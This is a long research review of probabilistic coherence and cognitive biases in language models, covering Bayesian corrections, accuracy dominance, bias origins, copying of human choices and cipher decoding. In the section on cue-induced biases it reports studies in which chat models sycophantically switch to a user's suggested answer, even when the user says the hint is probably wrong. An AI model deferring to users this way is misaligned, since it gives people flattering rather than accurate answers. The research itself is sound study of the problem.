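Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked gpt-oss-120B for each stock-return forecast five times. It gave the same answer all five times in 95% of cases, and averaging the answers made them only slightly more coherent. This counts against random variation as the main cause of the incoherence, and against the idea that this model draws a fresh small sample for each answer. Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026), in *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, found that GPT-5's estimates for an event and its negation added up to almost exactly 1, though it still made some conjunction errors. Its answers fitted early models based on quantum probability, an alternative to the classical axioms, better than later versions that include noise.

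### When the pull improves accuracy

Whatever its cause in a particular model, a pull towards 50% can improve accuracy in the same way as a simple rule, by adding some statistical bias but reducing variance. The expected squared error of the Bayesian Sampler's estimate is:

$$\left(\frac{\beta(1-2\theta)}{N+2\beta}\right)^2 + \frac{N\theta(1-\theta)}{(N+2\beta)^2}$$

The first term is the squared bias and the second is the variance. The raw frequency, S/N, has no bias and a variance of θ(1 − θ)/N. With N = 10 and β = 1, the results for two true probabilities are:

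| True probability | Average estimate after the pull | Squared error of the raw frequency | Squared error after the pull |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.30 | 0.333 | 0.0210 | 0.0157 |
| 0.02 | 0.100 | 0.0020 | 0.0078 |

The correction cuts the error by a quarter for the moderately likely event but nearly quadruples it for the rare one. With these settings, it lowers the error when the true probability is between about 0.14 and 0.86 and raises it outside that range.

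Whether pulling estimates toward the middle improves accuracy therefore depends on how common extreme probabilities are. If all probabilities are equally common, the average error falls from 0.0167 to 0.0139. Zhu and colleagues estimated a more realistic spread from how often British texts use phrases such as "doubtful" and "likely", and what numbers people attach to them. The best-fitting β was 0.27, which puts many probabilities near 0 or 1. If events followed that spread, using β = 1 would raise the average error from 0.0088 to 0.0106, while using β = 0.27 would lower it to 0.0083. However, the phrases reflect how people talk about chances, which may not match how often such chances arise. Someone defending a model's incoherence as a good adaptation would need to show that the size of the pull suits the questions people ask it, because a correction that works well for football matches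 could do serious harm when the model estimates the risk of rare accidents.

The pull can improve accuracy without causing incoherence. The Bayesian Sampler corrects each estimate separately, starting from a prior average of 50% for A, for "B and not A" and for "A or B". Those priors are already incoherent, because the first two should add up to the third. A reasoner could instead count three exclusive outcomes (A, "B and not A", and neither) and add one imaginary case to each. With ten real cases, the average estimates for A, "B and not A" and "A or B" would then be 4/13, 3/13 and 7/13, which satisfy the identity exactly. In the running example, the total expected squared error of the three estimates is 0.062 for raw frequencies, 0.047 for the Bayesian Sampler and 0.039 for this joint correction.

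The joint correction requires knowing which questions belong together. A model that gets each question in a new conversation may not have this information. When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 related questions in one prompt, gpt-oss-120B's incoherence almost disappeared.

### Accuracy dominance

Advocates of coherence can reply more generally by citing accuracy dominance, the result that for any incoherent set of estimates, some coherent set is more accurate however events turn out. It holds for squared error and other standard measures, and unlike the Dutch book argument, it doesn't depend on anyone placing a bet. Zhu, Newall and colleagues (2022), in *Clarifying the relationship between coherence and accuracy in probability judgments*, credit it to work by James Joyce, Hannes Leitgeb and Richard Pettigrew.

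The running example shows why it works. The estimates 0.333, 0.25 and 0.5 can be plotted as a point in three-dimensional space. All coherent triples lie on a plane, where the first two numbers add up to the third. The possible outcomes lie on the same plane. For instance, if A happens, the true values are 1, 0 and 1. By Pythagoras' theorem, moving the point straight onto the plane brings it closer to every point on the plane. The first two estimates add up to 0.083 more than the third, so the move splits this surplus equally, lowering the first two by 0.028 each and raising the third by 0.028. The nearest coherent triple is 0.306, 0.222 and 0.528.

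| What happens | Squared error before | Squared error after |
|---|---:|---:|
| A | 0.7569 | 0.7546 |
| B but not A | 0.9236 | 0.9213 |
| Neither | 0.4236 | 0.4213 |

The error falls by 0.0023 in every case. That is less than 1% of the total error, but most of the total comes from chance, which no forecaster can remove. The squared error of these average estimates, measured against the true probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, falls from 0.0036 to 0.0013.

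The improvement needs no new evidence about A or B. It is also compatible with the Bayesian Sampler, because one can correct each estimate for small samples and then reconcile the results. If the pull improves accuracy, that may justify how a model arrives at its estimates, but it doesn't justify leaving a contradiction once someone has noticed it.

Accuracy dominance provides very little guidance about the truth. The correction made the third estimate worse, moving it from exactly 0.5 to 0.528, and no one could have predicted this from the three numbers alone. Li and colleagues point out that a system could pass all their checks by always answering one third when asked whether a label applied and two thirds when asked whether it didn't. Its answers would be perfectly coherent even though they ignored the rest of the question.

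### Does coherence predict accuracy?

Coherence is relevant to accuracy but doesn't guarantee it, so how strongly the two are linked is an empirical question. The link is hard to measure because perfectly accurate estimates are automatically coherent, and carelessness reduces both coherence and accuracy. A correlation between the coherence and accuracy of the same estimates may therefore provide little information about the forecaster.

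Zhu, Newall and colleagues tested whether more coherent estimates were also more accurate in a study of 268 people, including 186 experienced poker players. Participants estimated, for example, how many times in 1,000 deals three cards would show one suit, two suits or three. Those three answers should add up to 1,000. The researchers compared each person's coherence on one set of questions with their accuracy on a different set, which gave 30 correlations in each of three groups. Of the 90 correlations, 68 were significantly positive and none was significantly negative. The poker experts were both more coherent and more accurate than the others.

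The study also offers an explanation for why the economists' coherence and accuracy on prostate cancer screening were unrelated. When the researchers simulated the study of economists with the Bayesian Sampler, the expected correlation was only 0.09, and the design had about a one in five chance of detecting it. The economists' results are therefore weak evidence that coherence doesn't matter. However, the simulation assumes that people differ in how many cases they imagine, and the link between coherence and accuracy may be stronger in a small world like a deck of cards than elsewhere.

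Andrews and Sarkar compared 15 language-model systems on the probabilities they gave to 14 related events about a stock's return the next day. They measured incoherence by the largest Dutch-book profit per dollar staked, and accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome. The rankings on the two measures were very similar, with a correlation of 0.91. But incoherence varied about a hundredfold, from 0.002 to 0.199, while the Brier score varied only from 0.197 to 0.216. Daily stock returns are so hard to predict that even a much more coherent forecaster can be only slightly more accurate. Some of the correlation may also be automatic, because both measures use the same forecasts.

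Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, looked for the link within each model, using invented cases with known probabilities. In one, several news sources with different track records report on whether a textile plant will close. The model estimates the probability of closure directly. In separate conversations, it estimates the chance that one source is careful and the probability of closure if that source is careful or careless. By the law of total probability, these should combine to give the direct answer:

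$$0.258\times0.114 + 0.742\times0.374 = 0.307$$

In all seven 2026 models that Potash tested, direct answers tended to be further from the truth when they differed more from the combined answers, with correlations from 0.40 to 0.62. Part of this correlation is unavoidable, because two answers that are far apart can't both be right, but the gap is still a useful warning when there is no answer key.

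A gap between a model's direct answer and its combined answer doesn't show which one to trust. Where the gap was large, Gemini 3.8 Flash's combined answer was closer to the truth 64% of the time, but Claude Haiku 5.5's was closer only 28% of the time. Across all cases, the combined answer was closer between 39% and 49% of the time, depending on the model. Always replacing the direct answer with the combined one would make a model's answers consistent but would move them away from the truth more often than not.

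Joy (2026), in *Do System One Decisions Add Up?*, found larger effects in a practical task, classifying customer requests into 150 types. Jev and an open model called Laya each chose a type directly. They also estimated the probability of each of ten broad categories and of each type within its category. Joy multiplied the two to get a probability for each type, which guarantees that the type and category probabilities agree. Using the multiplied probabilities raised Laya's accuracy by 21.3 percentage points and lowered Jev's by 22.9. These results don't conflict with accuracy dominance, which guarantees that some small adjustment to all the estimates would improve accuracy. Joy's method instead keeps one set of estimates and discards the other.

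Repairing incoherence can work well when the contradiction is a sign of ignorance. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, give the example of a model that has no information about Kang Ji-hwan but is 60% confident that he was born in 1980 and 60% confident that he was born in 1990. They note that this may be partly reasonable, because being asked about a date is some evidence for it. On 1,000 trivia questions, Qwen3-8B's total confidence in rival answers was higher on average for the questions it got wrong.

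Their method divides the model's confidence in an answer by this total whenever the total exceeds 1, then averages the result with how often the model gives the same answer when asked repeatedly. This improved calibration, the match between confidence and the share of answers that are right. On two sets of factual questions, the average calibration error was 0.077 and 0.092 lower than with the best alternative. With ten calls to the model, the method produced better-calibrated confidence than asking the same question 100 times.

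Improving calibration directly doesn't necessarily make a model coherent. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, found that common methods for reducing calibration error left coherence violations unchanged. Models also gave lower confidence to the logically easier of two questions 31% of the time. A calibration score may not reveal this because it averages over many questions, so overconfidence on some can offset underconfidence on others.

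## Where the biases come from

How a model acquired a bias partly determines whether the bias counts as a good adaptation. Suppose a model's probability estimates lean towards 50%. This may fit the world if the model learned it from how often real events have moderate probabilities, but if the model learned it from people who answered surveys carelessly, it fits only what those people wrote. The origin also matters to a developer who wants to remove the bias, because repeating post-training takes much less time than repeating pretraining.

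### Three explanations and what they predict

The simplest explanation is that models copy human biases from their training text. People wrote that text, and a model that predicts what they write will reproduce their biased judgments. If so, a model's biases should match the human behavior described in its training text, and should change when those descriptions change. The model shouldn't have biases that people lack, and a model trained on data without human judgments shouldn't have human biases.

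Another explanation is that models acquire biases from the statistics of their data, as people may from experience. Suppose a model learns only from correct sums about money, most of them involving small amounts. It gets a lot of practice at telling $10 from $20 and very little at telling $110 from $120, so it may come to treat the second gap as smaller, as people often do. This explanation predicts that a model can develop a human-like bias without any record of human judgments, and that the bias will change with the frequencies in the data. It is close to the teleological approach, which also starts from the training task and text.

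Other researchers attribute the biases to post-training. If they are right, base models should lack the bias, and two different base models given the same post-training should end up with similar biases.

A bias can have more than one of these origins. Copying and learning from statistics are ways a model can get a bias, whereas the post-training explanation is about when it gets one. For instance, a model could copy people's biases from the example answers used in post-training.

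### Swapping the instruction data

Early evidence on how post-training affects biases was mixed. Kraishan cites one study in which biases of earlier GPT models weakened or vanished in ChatGPT, and another in which instruction training introduced biases absent from the base model. Comparing one model before and after training can't settle whether post-training adds or removes biases, because the result may depend on that base model, those instructions or chance.

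Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, separated these causes by swapping instruction data between two open base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B. OLMo's usual instruction data, Tulu-2, consists of conversations with several turns. T5's usual data, Flan, covers more than 1,000 language tasks in a question-and-answer format. Itzhak and colleagues trained each base model on each dataset three times, with different random seeds, which change the order of the examples and some of the starting values. To save computing power, they updated only a small set of added parameters and used 350,000 of Flan's 15 million examples.

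They then measured 32 biases in every model, 30 of them with Malberg and colleagues' tests, and treated the 32 scores as a point in a 32-dimensional space. If the instruction data cause the biases, models with the same instructions should lie close together. If pretraining causes them, models with the same base should. One measure of this is the silhouette score, which for each model is:

$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

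Here a is the model's average distance from the others in its own group, and b is its average distance from the models in the other group. An average score near 1 means the groups are compact and far apart, and a score near 0 means they overlap.

| How the models are grouped | Score using 32 average biases | Score using 6,000 scenario results |
|---|---:|---:|
| By base model | 0.104 | 0.066 |
| By instruction data | 0.028 | 0.034 |
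| At random | 0.014 | 0.006 |

Grouping by base model worked best on both sets of scores. An algorithm given only the scenario results also sorted the models by base, with two exceptions. Itzhak and colleagues found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had trained on two instruction datasets without these shortcuts.

The base model therefore has more influence than the instruction data, but neither explains very much. All the scores are close to zero, and models with different bases were only about 12% further apart than models with the same base. This experiment also can't separate the effect of pretraining text from the effects of architecture and size, because OLMo and T5 differ in both. The replication partly addresses this, because the Llama and Mistral models had the same number of parameters.

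The title's claim that pretraining plants the biases also needs qualifying. Before instruction training, the two base models had hardly any belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. Training on their usual instructions raised T5's score on valid arguments from −0.03 to 0.50 and lowered OLMo's from 0.04 to −0.32. When the instructions were swapped, most T5 models still had positive scores and most OLMo models had negative ones. Instruction training brought the bias out, and the base model largely determined its direction. Itzhak and colleagues attribute this to a "latent bias" acquired in pretraining, which they inferred from later behaviour but did not measure. Their design also can't distinguish copying from learning statistics, because a model could do either in pretraining.

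### What post-training adds

A study of another model's training stages found a similar pattern in a different kind of bias. In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) asked Olmo-3-7B to make 4,442 arbitrary choices, such as naming a random popular butterfly. They asked each question 30 times, then set it in 30 everyday scenarios, such as choosing a butterfly for a birthday invitation. After supervised fine-tuning, the model always named the monarch when asked directly and did so in 93% of the scenarios. It chose 42 as its random number 73% of the time when asked directly, but only 13% of the time in scenarios such as picking a raffle ticket.

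Vo and colleagues call preferences like the one for the monarch deep, and those like the one for 42 shallow. The base model had deep preferences on 9.8% of the questions, and the fully trained model had them on 12.6%. Shallow preferences grew from 8.0% to 38.9%, increasing after every stage of post-training. These results may not carry over to framing or anchoring, because naming the monarch every time is a poor way to choose at random but breaks no rule of probability. They do suggest why so many measured biases change with the wording of the question, since post-training can make a model repeat one answer to a particular prompt without giving it a stable preference.

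Comparisons between base models and chat models also have to account for format. When a user adds "I think the answer is B" to a multiple-choice question, a model that would have answered correctly may switch to B. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested for such switching with seven kinds of misleading cue. Four of the five base models switched at most about 4% as often as the chat models made from them. The paper concludes that post-training is largely responsible for the switching.

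Three months later, three of the same researchers, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), came to a different view in *Many Biases, One Circuit*. They point out that most base models rarely answer correctly when questions are in chat format, so they have few correct answers to switch from. When the researchers used plain text, base models switched often. Post-training significantly reduced switching in four of six model families and increased it in one.

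The later paper traces the behaviour to certain attention heads, the transformer components that carry information from one part of a text to another. In three models, resetting eight heads to their state without the cue reversed 69% to 92% of the switches, while resetting eight random heads reversed at most 8%. Copying the base model's settings for the main heads into a chat model barely changed its behaviour, so post-training had not built the tendency into those heads. Post-training did affect when the model used them. Training a Llama base model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none with a misleading cue, made it switch in chat format as often as a model trained on 939,000 examples. The last stage of reinforcement learning strengthened the effect of cues in 12 of 13 comparisons.

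For these cues, pretraining supplies the mechanism, and post-training activates it in conversation and strengthens it. Following a user's hint arguably suits the environment, because such hints are often right. When Gupta and colleagues cut one small model's attention to the hint by 90%, they removed 75% of the errors that wrong hints had added, but also 76% of the accuracy that correct hints had added. This defence fails when the user warns that the hint is probably wrong. Even when the user began, "I know nothing about this topic and I'm almost certainly wrong", the same model chose the user's suggested option 71% of the time, compared with 14% without a hint.

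Post-training better explains the models' preference for answering "no" to moral questions. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of a model that says "no" both to leaving an important call to help a roommate and to staying on the call. *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) found that people don't share this bias, so the models can't simply have copied it from people's moral judgments. The models also preferred inaction to action more strongly than people did.

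According to PsyPost, the researchers compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to find the source of the biases. One was the base model, one was trained as a chatbot, and the third, Centaur, had other additional training. They concluded that both biases probably come from chatbot training. The problem with chat formats may also affect this comparison, so repeating it with several formats would be useful.

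Even a bias that first appears in post-training may have come indirectly from pretraining. Preference tuning often uses a reward model, a separate language model that scores the assistant's answers. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that these scores depend persistently on the reward model's base model. The assistant can then acquire a bias from the pretraining of a different model.

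Architecture is another possible source. Wu, Guo and Yiu (2026), in *Bias by Necessity*, argue that anchoring and order effects are unavoidable in a system that reads from left to right, because earlier words can influence how it processes later ones but not the reverse. Their proof about order effects shows only that rearranging some inputs will change some answers, not that the change is large or that it favours whatever comes first.

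### Copying people's choices

To test the copying explanation directly, researchers can tell a model what people do and see whether it does the same. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, tested two 2024 models this way, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B. They invented a country with two currencies, Tenits and Tanas, that exchange one for one. In the first study, they told the models that people would rather have 11 Tenits than 12 Tanas, and described three similar choices. Each model then chose between a fixed sum in one of the currencies and a lottery with equal chances of paying 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas. In other sessions, the researchers swapped the currencies' names.

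The models took the fixed sum more often when it was in the currency that people liked. They followed people's taste in 37.5% of sessions when the fixed sum was 10, equal to the lottery's average value, and still did so in 17% when it was 5, half that value. Yechiam and Tarabeih acknowledge that this isn't necessarily irrational, because people might have had an unstated reason to prefer Tenits.

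The second study changed the reported choices so that people chose 12 Tenits over 11 Tanas. Almost anyone would choose the larger number, so the choice reveals no preference for either currency. The effect was about as strong as before. In every session, GPT-4o explained that people preferred the currency they had chosen.

This looks like copying without understanding, but the prompt somewhat encouraged it by introducing the examples with the statement that "people tend to treat them differently". A cooperative reader would expect the examples to show how. A prompt without that statement would more fairly test whether models infer preferences from choices that reveal none.

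The other studies concerned loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. The models accepted or rejected coin flips that paid $6 for a win and cost various amounts for a loss. Yechiam and Tarabeih calculated a coefficient, λ, from the largest loss a model accepted and the smallest it rejected:

$$\lambda = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{6}{\text{smallest loss rejected}} + \frac{6}{\text{largest loss accepted}}\right)$$

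A model that accepts a bet with a $4 loss but rejects one with a $5 loss has a λ of 1.35. A model that accepts every favourable bet but rejects the even bet, which has a $6 loss, has a λ of 1.1, so values around 1 show little or no loss aversion.

When the prompt described an experiment with loss-averse participants, Qwen's λ was 1.74. When it described participants who sought out risky gains, λ was about 0.94. The size of the experiment, 10,583 participants or 43, made no difference. The smaller experiment deserves less trust, so the models seem to have adopted the reported behaviour regardless of how good the evidence was.

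Yechiam and Tarabeih then gave the models the abstracts of real papers on loss aversion. One paper estimated an average λ of 1.96 from 150 studies, another 1.31, and a third, of which Yechiam was an author, 1.07. GPT-4o's λ was 1.79 after the first abstract and 1.04 after the third. Qwen's differed much less, at 1.17 after the first and 1.05 after the third. The effect persisted when GPT-4o received the full papers, which describe loss aversion as a bias. Yechiam and Tarabeih conclude that research on biases can become a self-fulfilling prophecy.

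These results show how a model responds to a report in its prompt rather than what it learned in training. The prompt also included an instruction to answer "using only the information provided below". A model choosing a gamble based on a paper about loss aversion might reasonably interpret this as a request to act like the people in the paper.

The condition without a paper is better evidence about training, and it counts against the idea that GPT-4o copied loss aversion from its training text. In that condition its λ was 1.09, about what the formula gives for a gambler with no loss aversion. The training text very probably contained many descriptions of loss-averse people, and a model that simply reproduced them would have scored much higher. The newer models in Kraishan's tests tended away from loss aversion.

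Models therefore seem to copy people only when the prompt calls for it. Bose, for example, found conformity and framing effects only when the prompt named the experiment. Anchoring doesn't fit this account well. A model imitating people would move about halfway towards an anchor whether or not it knew the answer, but Bose's model used the anchor only when it had no other basis for an answer. Anchoring looks more like using a hint in the prompt, as models do with misleading cues in multiple-choice questions.

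### Learning from correct sums

A model that has never read anything written by people can't copy their judgments. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024), in *Language Models Trained to Do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice*, built one called Arithmetic-GPT. It has 10 million parameters and learned only from a million computer-generated equations, such as 0.5 × 100 = 50. They chose this kind of sum because a person deciding whether to take a gamble could work out its expected value, the average payoff:

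$$EV = \sum_i p_i x_i$$

Here xᵢ is each possible payoff and pᵢ is its probability.

In one version of the training data, the numbers had realistic frequencies. The amounts of money followed the distribution of payments from British bank accounts, in which sums between 10 and 20 are about seven times as common as sums between 110 and 120. The probabilities followed the distribution that Zhu, Sanborn and Chater had estimated from British texts, so about 60% of them were below 0.1 or above 0.9. In another version, every amount and every probability was equally common. The researchers also made versions of both in which half the answers had the wrong sign. (A note to their results describes these instead as having random signs and no answers.)

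For each gamble, the researchers recorded Arithmetic-GPT's embedding, the list of 320 numbers that represents the sum inside the model. They fitted a regression to predict how many people had chosen each option from these embeddings. Arithmetic-GPT itself never chose between gambles. The largest set of human choices, choices13k, covers about 13,000 problems. The table shows how much of the variation in people's choices the regression explained, first on the problems used to fit it and then on problems held back for testing.

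| Training data | Problems used for fitting | Held-back problems |
|---|---:|---:|
| Realistic frequencies | 70.8% | 57.7% |
| Uniform frequencies | 69.3% | 56.4% |
| Realistic frequencies, half the signs wrong | 61.4% | 38.5% |
| No training | 21.0% | 33.1% |

The figures in the two columns come from slightly different calculations, which may be why the untrained model did better on the held-back problems. For comparison, the difference in expected value between the options explained 31.6% of the variation in the first column, and prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of risky choice, explained 51.5%.

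Most of the improvement came from learning correct arithmetic. Realistic frequencies added only 1.5 percentage points in the first column and 1.3 in the second. The paper emphasises their importance, but its appendix shows that they matter little for these choices. Across nine combinations of number frequencies, including some very unrealistic ones, the share explained on held-back problems ranged only from 55.5% to 57.7%. Frequencies mattered more for choices between smaller payments soon and larger ones later, where the range was 77.5% to 85.9%. The best result there came from amounts even more concentrated on small sums than real payments are.

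The realistic version's one clear advantage was that its embeddings, when reduced to a single dimension, showed more distortions like those in prospect theory than the other versions' did. Probabilities near 50% were bunched together, large amounts were compressed, and losses counted for more than gains. But losses weighed only 1.4 times as much as gains, while the typical figure for people is about 2.25.

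A model also might not make the human choices that its embeddings help to predict. The researchers tested Llama 3, an ordinary language model with 70 billion parameters, in two ways. A regression on its embeddings, fitted to human choices, explained 66.2% of the variation in those choices, but the probabilities Llama 3 gave to the options when asked to choose explained only 14.2%. Arithmetic-GPT therefore shows that a model can learn useful information about risky choice without reading about people, but it is weak evidence that the frequencies of real-world numbers give language models their biases about risk.

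Realistic statistics seem to matter more in *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning*, which introduces ERMI (ecologically rational meta-learned inference). The researchers had Claude 2 write about 10,000 tasks in which a learner must discover how one quantity, such as body weight, depends on another, such as calories eaten. About three quarters of the relationships were straight lines, and most of these sloped upwards. A neural network then learned to solve the tasks from examples.

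The network had a smaller error on rising lines than on falling ones (0.53 against 0.93), and people also find rising lines easier. It predicted people's behaviour better than a similar network trained on tasks from a hand-made formula. When people continued a curve beyond the data they had seen, the average squared difference between their estimates and the network's was 0.022, compared with 0.042 for the other network.

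Across 15 experiments, the researchers applied the same method to sorting objects into categories and choosing between options. In the choice tasks, networks learned heuristics that Gigerenzer's programme had described in people. A network trained on problems that ranked the clues by importance relied mainly on one clue, while a network trained on problems that gave only each clue's direction weighted them about equally. ERMI sometimes beat its rivals only narrowly. In one experiment on categories, it was the best account of an estimated 43% of participants, compared with 41% for an older theory.

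Expecting a rising line is a sensible way to use limited evidence if most relationships in daily life are rising lines. However, the tasks were written by a language model, Claude 2. The researchers asked it for realistic values rather than people's guesses, but it had learned about calories and weight from human writing. If people write mostly about simple, rising relationships because those are the ones they notice, the human bias was already in the tasks. The researchers found similar patterns in collections of real data, which is some evidence that the tasks reflect the environment, although people also decide which data to collect. They acknowledge that limits on human thinking may already be present in the material. ERMI therefore can't fully establish whether a bias was copied from people or learned from the environment. Arithmetic-GPT avoids this problem because a program generated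 its sums, but giving them realistic frequencies made little difference.

### Everyday problems that mislead people and models

People and language models also make similar mistakes on questions that neither is likely to have seen before. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, wrote several hundred short problems about everyday events and gave them to 142 people and 46 models. In one, a painting is north of Ali, Ali turns around, and the question is whether the painting is now north or south of Ali. The painting is still north, but people answered only 58% of problems like this correctly, little better than chance. They did somewhat better when the painting was replaced by a distant city.

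People answered 71% of the problems correctly. The kinds of problem they found hard were also hard for the models, with a correlation of 0.89 for Gemma 4 12B. Inattention doesn't fully explain the mistakes, because in a second group, people who got a problem wrong were much more likely than others to get it wrong when they saw it again, and some wrote justifications for their answers.

Small changes in content had large effects. In one problem, coffee is on a table, Ali turns on the stove, and the question is whether the coffee gets warmer or colder. About 79% of people correctly answered "colder". When the problem mentioned stew instead of coffee, fewer than 1% did. Gemma's answers also depended on irrelevant details, including some that affected people's answers.

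To find out why, Studdiford and Lupyan examined the models' attention heads, which they also call neurons. For each problem, they wrote three versions that changed the relation that matters, such as north to south, and three that changed only a detail, such as painting to mountain. They then ran the model on the original problem, replacing one head's activity with its activity on an altered version. They classed the head as content-sensitive if the replacement changed the answer more when it came from a version with a different detail, and as abstraction-sensitive if it changed the answer more when it came from a version with a different relation.

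Switching off the most content-sensitive attention heads quickly made Gemma's answers less like people's. Switching off the most abstraction-sensitive heads had less effect than switching off heads at random. The overall result was the same across 15 models. The models represented the abstract relations, but their resemblance to people depended mainly on the content-sensitive heads.

This fits learning from statistics better than copying. The problems were new, so the models are unlikely to have read people's answers to them. Stew and stoves go together in life as well as in text, so people and models could both learn to expect a hot stew. Counts of short word sequences and the predictions of GPT-2, a much weaker model, didn't account for the resemblance, so the models must have learned more than which words occur together. But the experiment didn't vary the models' training data, so it can't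 show that the training statistics caused the errors. Switching off content-sensitive heads also lowered accuracy more than switching off other heads, so some of the lost resemblance may come from this broader damage.

Studdiford and Lupyan argue that attending to content suits everyday life, where the right conclusion usually depends on the particular things involved. Some mistakes may come from reasonable readings of the question. Someone who mentions a stew and a stove normally means that the stove is heating the stew, and nearly every participant seems to have assumed this. Adding a statement that the stew stays on the table after Ali turns on the stove would show how many errors come from that assumption. A similar assumption would not excuse the wrong answers about north and south, because that problem gives all the information needed.

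The most accurate models resembled people less. DeepSeek-R1 answered 90% of the problems correctly and GPT-5.2 87%, both well above the human average, because they avoided many of the mistakes people made. Studdiford and Lupyan suggest that better post-training may have led these models to form abstractions suited to the task, but they did not examine either model's internal workings.

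## Whether more capable models reason more coherently

On everyday problems about stew and compass directions, the most accurate models avoided many of the mistakes that people made, so some errors disappear as models improve. But developers can improve a model by giving it more parameters, more training text or more practice at writing out its reasoning, and none of these necessarily makes its answers more coherent. A model may stop giving likely text in place of right answers but keep human-like biases, and a model free of both problems may still make decisions that don't match its stated beliefs.

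### Ciphers after reasoning training

Reasoning training did not at first remove the effect of output probability on accuracy. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated several of their earlier tests on o1-preview, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in September 2024 and has since replaced. It decoded 92% of the shift-cipher messages with the most probable answers and 47% of those with the least probable. It often scored higher than GPT-4 and the other models in the original study, but its accuracy, like theirs, fell as the answers became less likely.

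OpenAI hid o1-preview's reasoning from users but reported how many tokens it used, which provides another measure of difficulty. McCoy and colleagues varied output probability on four tasks, and on all four, o1-preview tended to use more tokens when the right answer was unlikely text.

Task frequency seemed to matter much less. On five tasks where earlier models had done far better on a common variant than on a rare one, o1-preview scored about the same on both. But its high scores left little room for a difference, so McCoy and colleagues made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1-preview sorted the list into alphabetical order much more accurately than into reverse order. With ciphers, it did equally well at shifts of 13 and 12 when the answer was a likely sentence, but better at 13, the common shift, when the answer was less likely.

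Token counts also showed a difference that was hardly visible in accuracy. When forming acronyms, o1-preview was right 100% of the time with first letters and 99.9% with second letters, but it used far more tokens on the second letters. It also used more tokens on the rare cipher than on the common one, though its token use hardly differed between variants of the other three tasks. On acronyms and ciphers, then, the model avoided most of the errors by reasoning for longer.

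McCoy and colleagues suggest two reasons why the effects survived. A model writes its reasoning one token at a time, so a likely word can displace the right one, just as it can in an answer. A model may also weigh several lines of reasoning and favour the one that ends in a more plausible sentence. Running a short program would avoid both problems, because the program's output doesn't depend on how likely the text is.

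A similar test shows that a model can state a cipher's rule correctly and still fail to apply it. Musawi and Lu (2025), in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, tested GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, in December 2024. They used 25 texts made of English words and 25 made of nonsense words. When they asked it to decode a message without restricting the format, it wrote out the letter substitutions first, with these results:

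| Text to recover | Shift of 3 | Shift of 6 | Shift of 9 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| English words | 100% | 80% | 68% |
| Nonsense words | 28% | 40% | 32% |

GPT-4o gave only the answer when encoding, and it encoded no English text correctly with a shift of six or nine. Musawi and Lu also asked for a table of letter substitutions with the answer. Nearly all the tables were in a valid format, and every substitution in those was correct. But for English texts, the accompanying answers were right only 10% of the time with a shift of six and 2% with a shift of nine.

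Musawi and Lu suspect that GPT-4o had memorised how common words look in code. Memorisation could explain its results with a shift of three, which is common in web text, but is a less convincing explanation for a shift of nine. A prior that favours real words would help with any shift, because the model could use it to correct a few misread letters. Nonsense words may also be harder because models split them into more tokens.

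General-purpose models have since become very good at ciphers. In autumn 2026, people used them to solve dozens of historical ciphers, according to The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026). Carter Church, an AI engineer, used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to decipher an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals in six hours, and needed to learn "very little" about codebreaking. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, said that AI had cracked most of them since mid-September.

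These successes show that models can now solve unfamiliar ciphers, but they are a poor test of the effect of output probability. The 1809 letter gives the positions of French and allied troops, as one would expect in a letter to a general. Without the key, a solver has to try possible solutions and keep the one that reads like a real message, so the preference for likely text that made GPT-4 write "own" instead of "owl" helps here. Testing whether this preference still causes errors would require messages with improbable contents.

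Tomokiyo expects some of the remaining ciphers to stay unsolved for years because there is less relevant data. This might be an effect of task frequency, but a shortage of coded text would hamper any codebreaker.

No published study appears to have repeated McCoy and colleagues' tests on the leading models of 2025 or 2026, so we don't know how large the effects are now. The original questions would probably be too easy for these models, so a new study would have to use harder ones, count tokens and stop the models from running code. It could also use the method in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026), which gives small open models random letters and asks which of the 26 possible shifts produced them. The letters contain no evidence about the shift, so any consistent preference must come from the model's prior.

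### Why larger models learn rarer tasks

Size alone should reduce the effect of task frequency, for reasons that Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, worked out on small artificial networks. They trained each network on 32 simple prediction tasks, some of which appeared much more often than others. All the tasks shared a limited number of features, which are quantities the network computes from its input. The value of a feature to the network as a whole, its utility, is:

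$$u_{k,j} = \pi_k\,\lambda_{k,j}$$

Here πₖ is the share of training examples that come from task k, and λₖ,ⱼ is how much the task's j-th feature reduces error on that task. A network with room for N features has the lowest total error when it keeps the N with the highest utility.

Suppose one task supplies 95% of the examples and another supplies 5%, and each task's features reduce the error by 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. Weighted by frequency, the common task's first four features have utilities of 0.95, 0.238, 0.106 and 0.059, while the rare task's best feature has a utility of 0.05. A network with room for four features will use all of them on the common task and learn nothing about the rare one, however long it trains. It would need room for a fifth to start learning the rare task.

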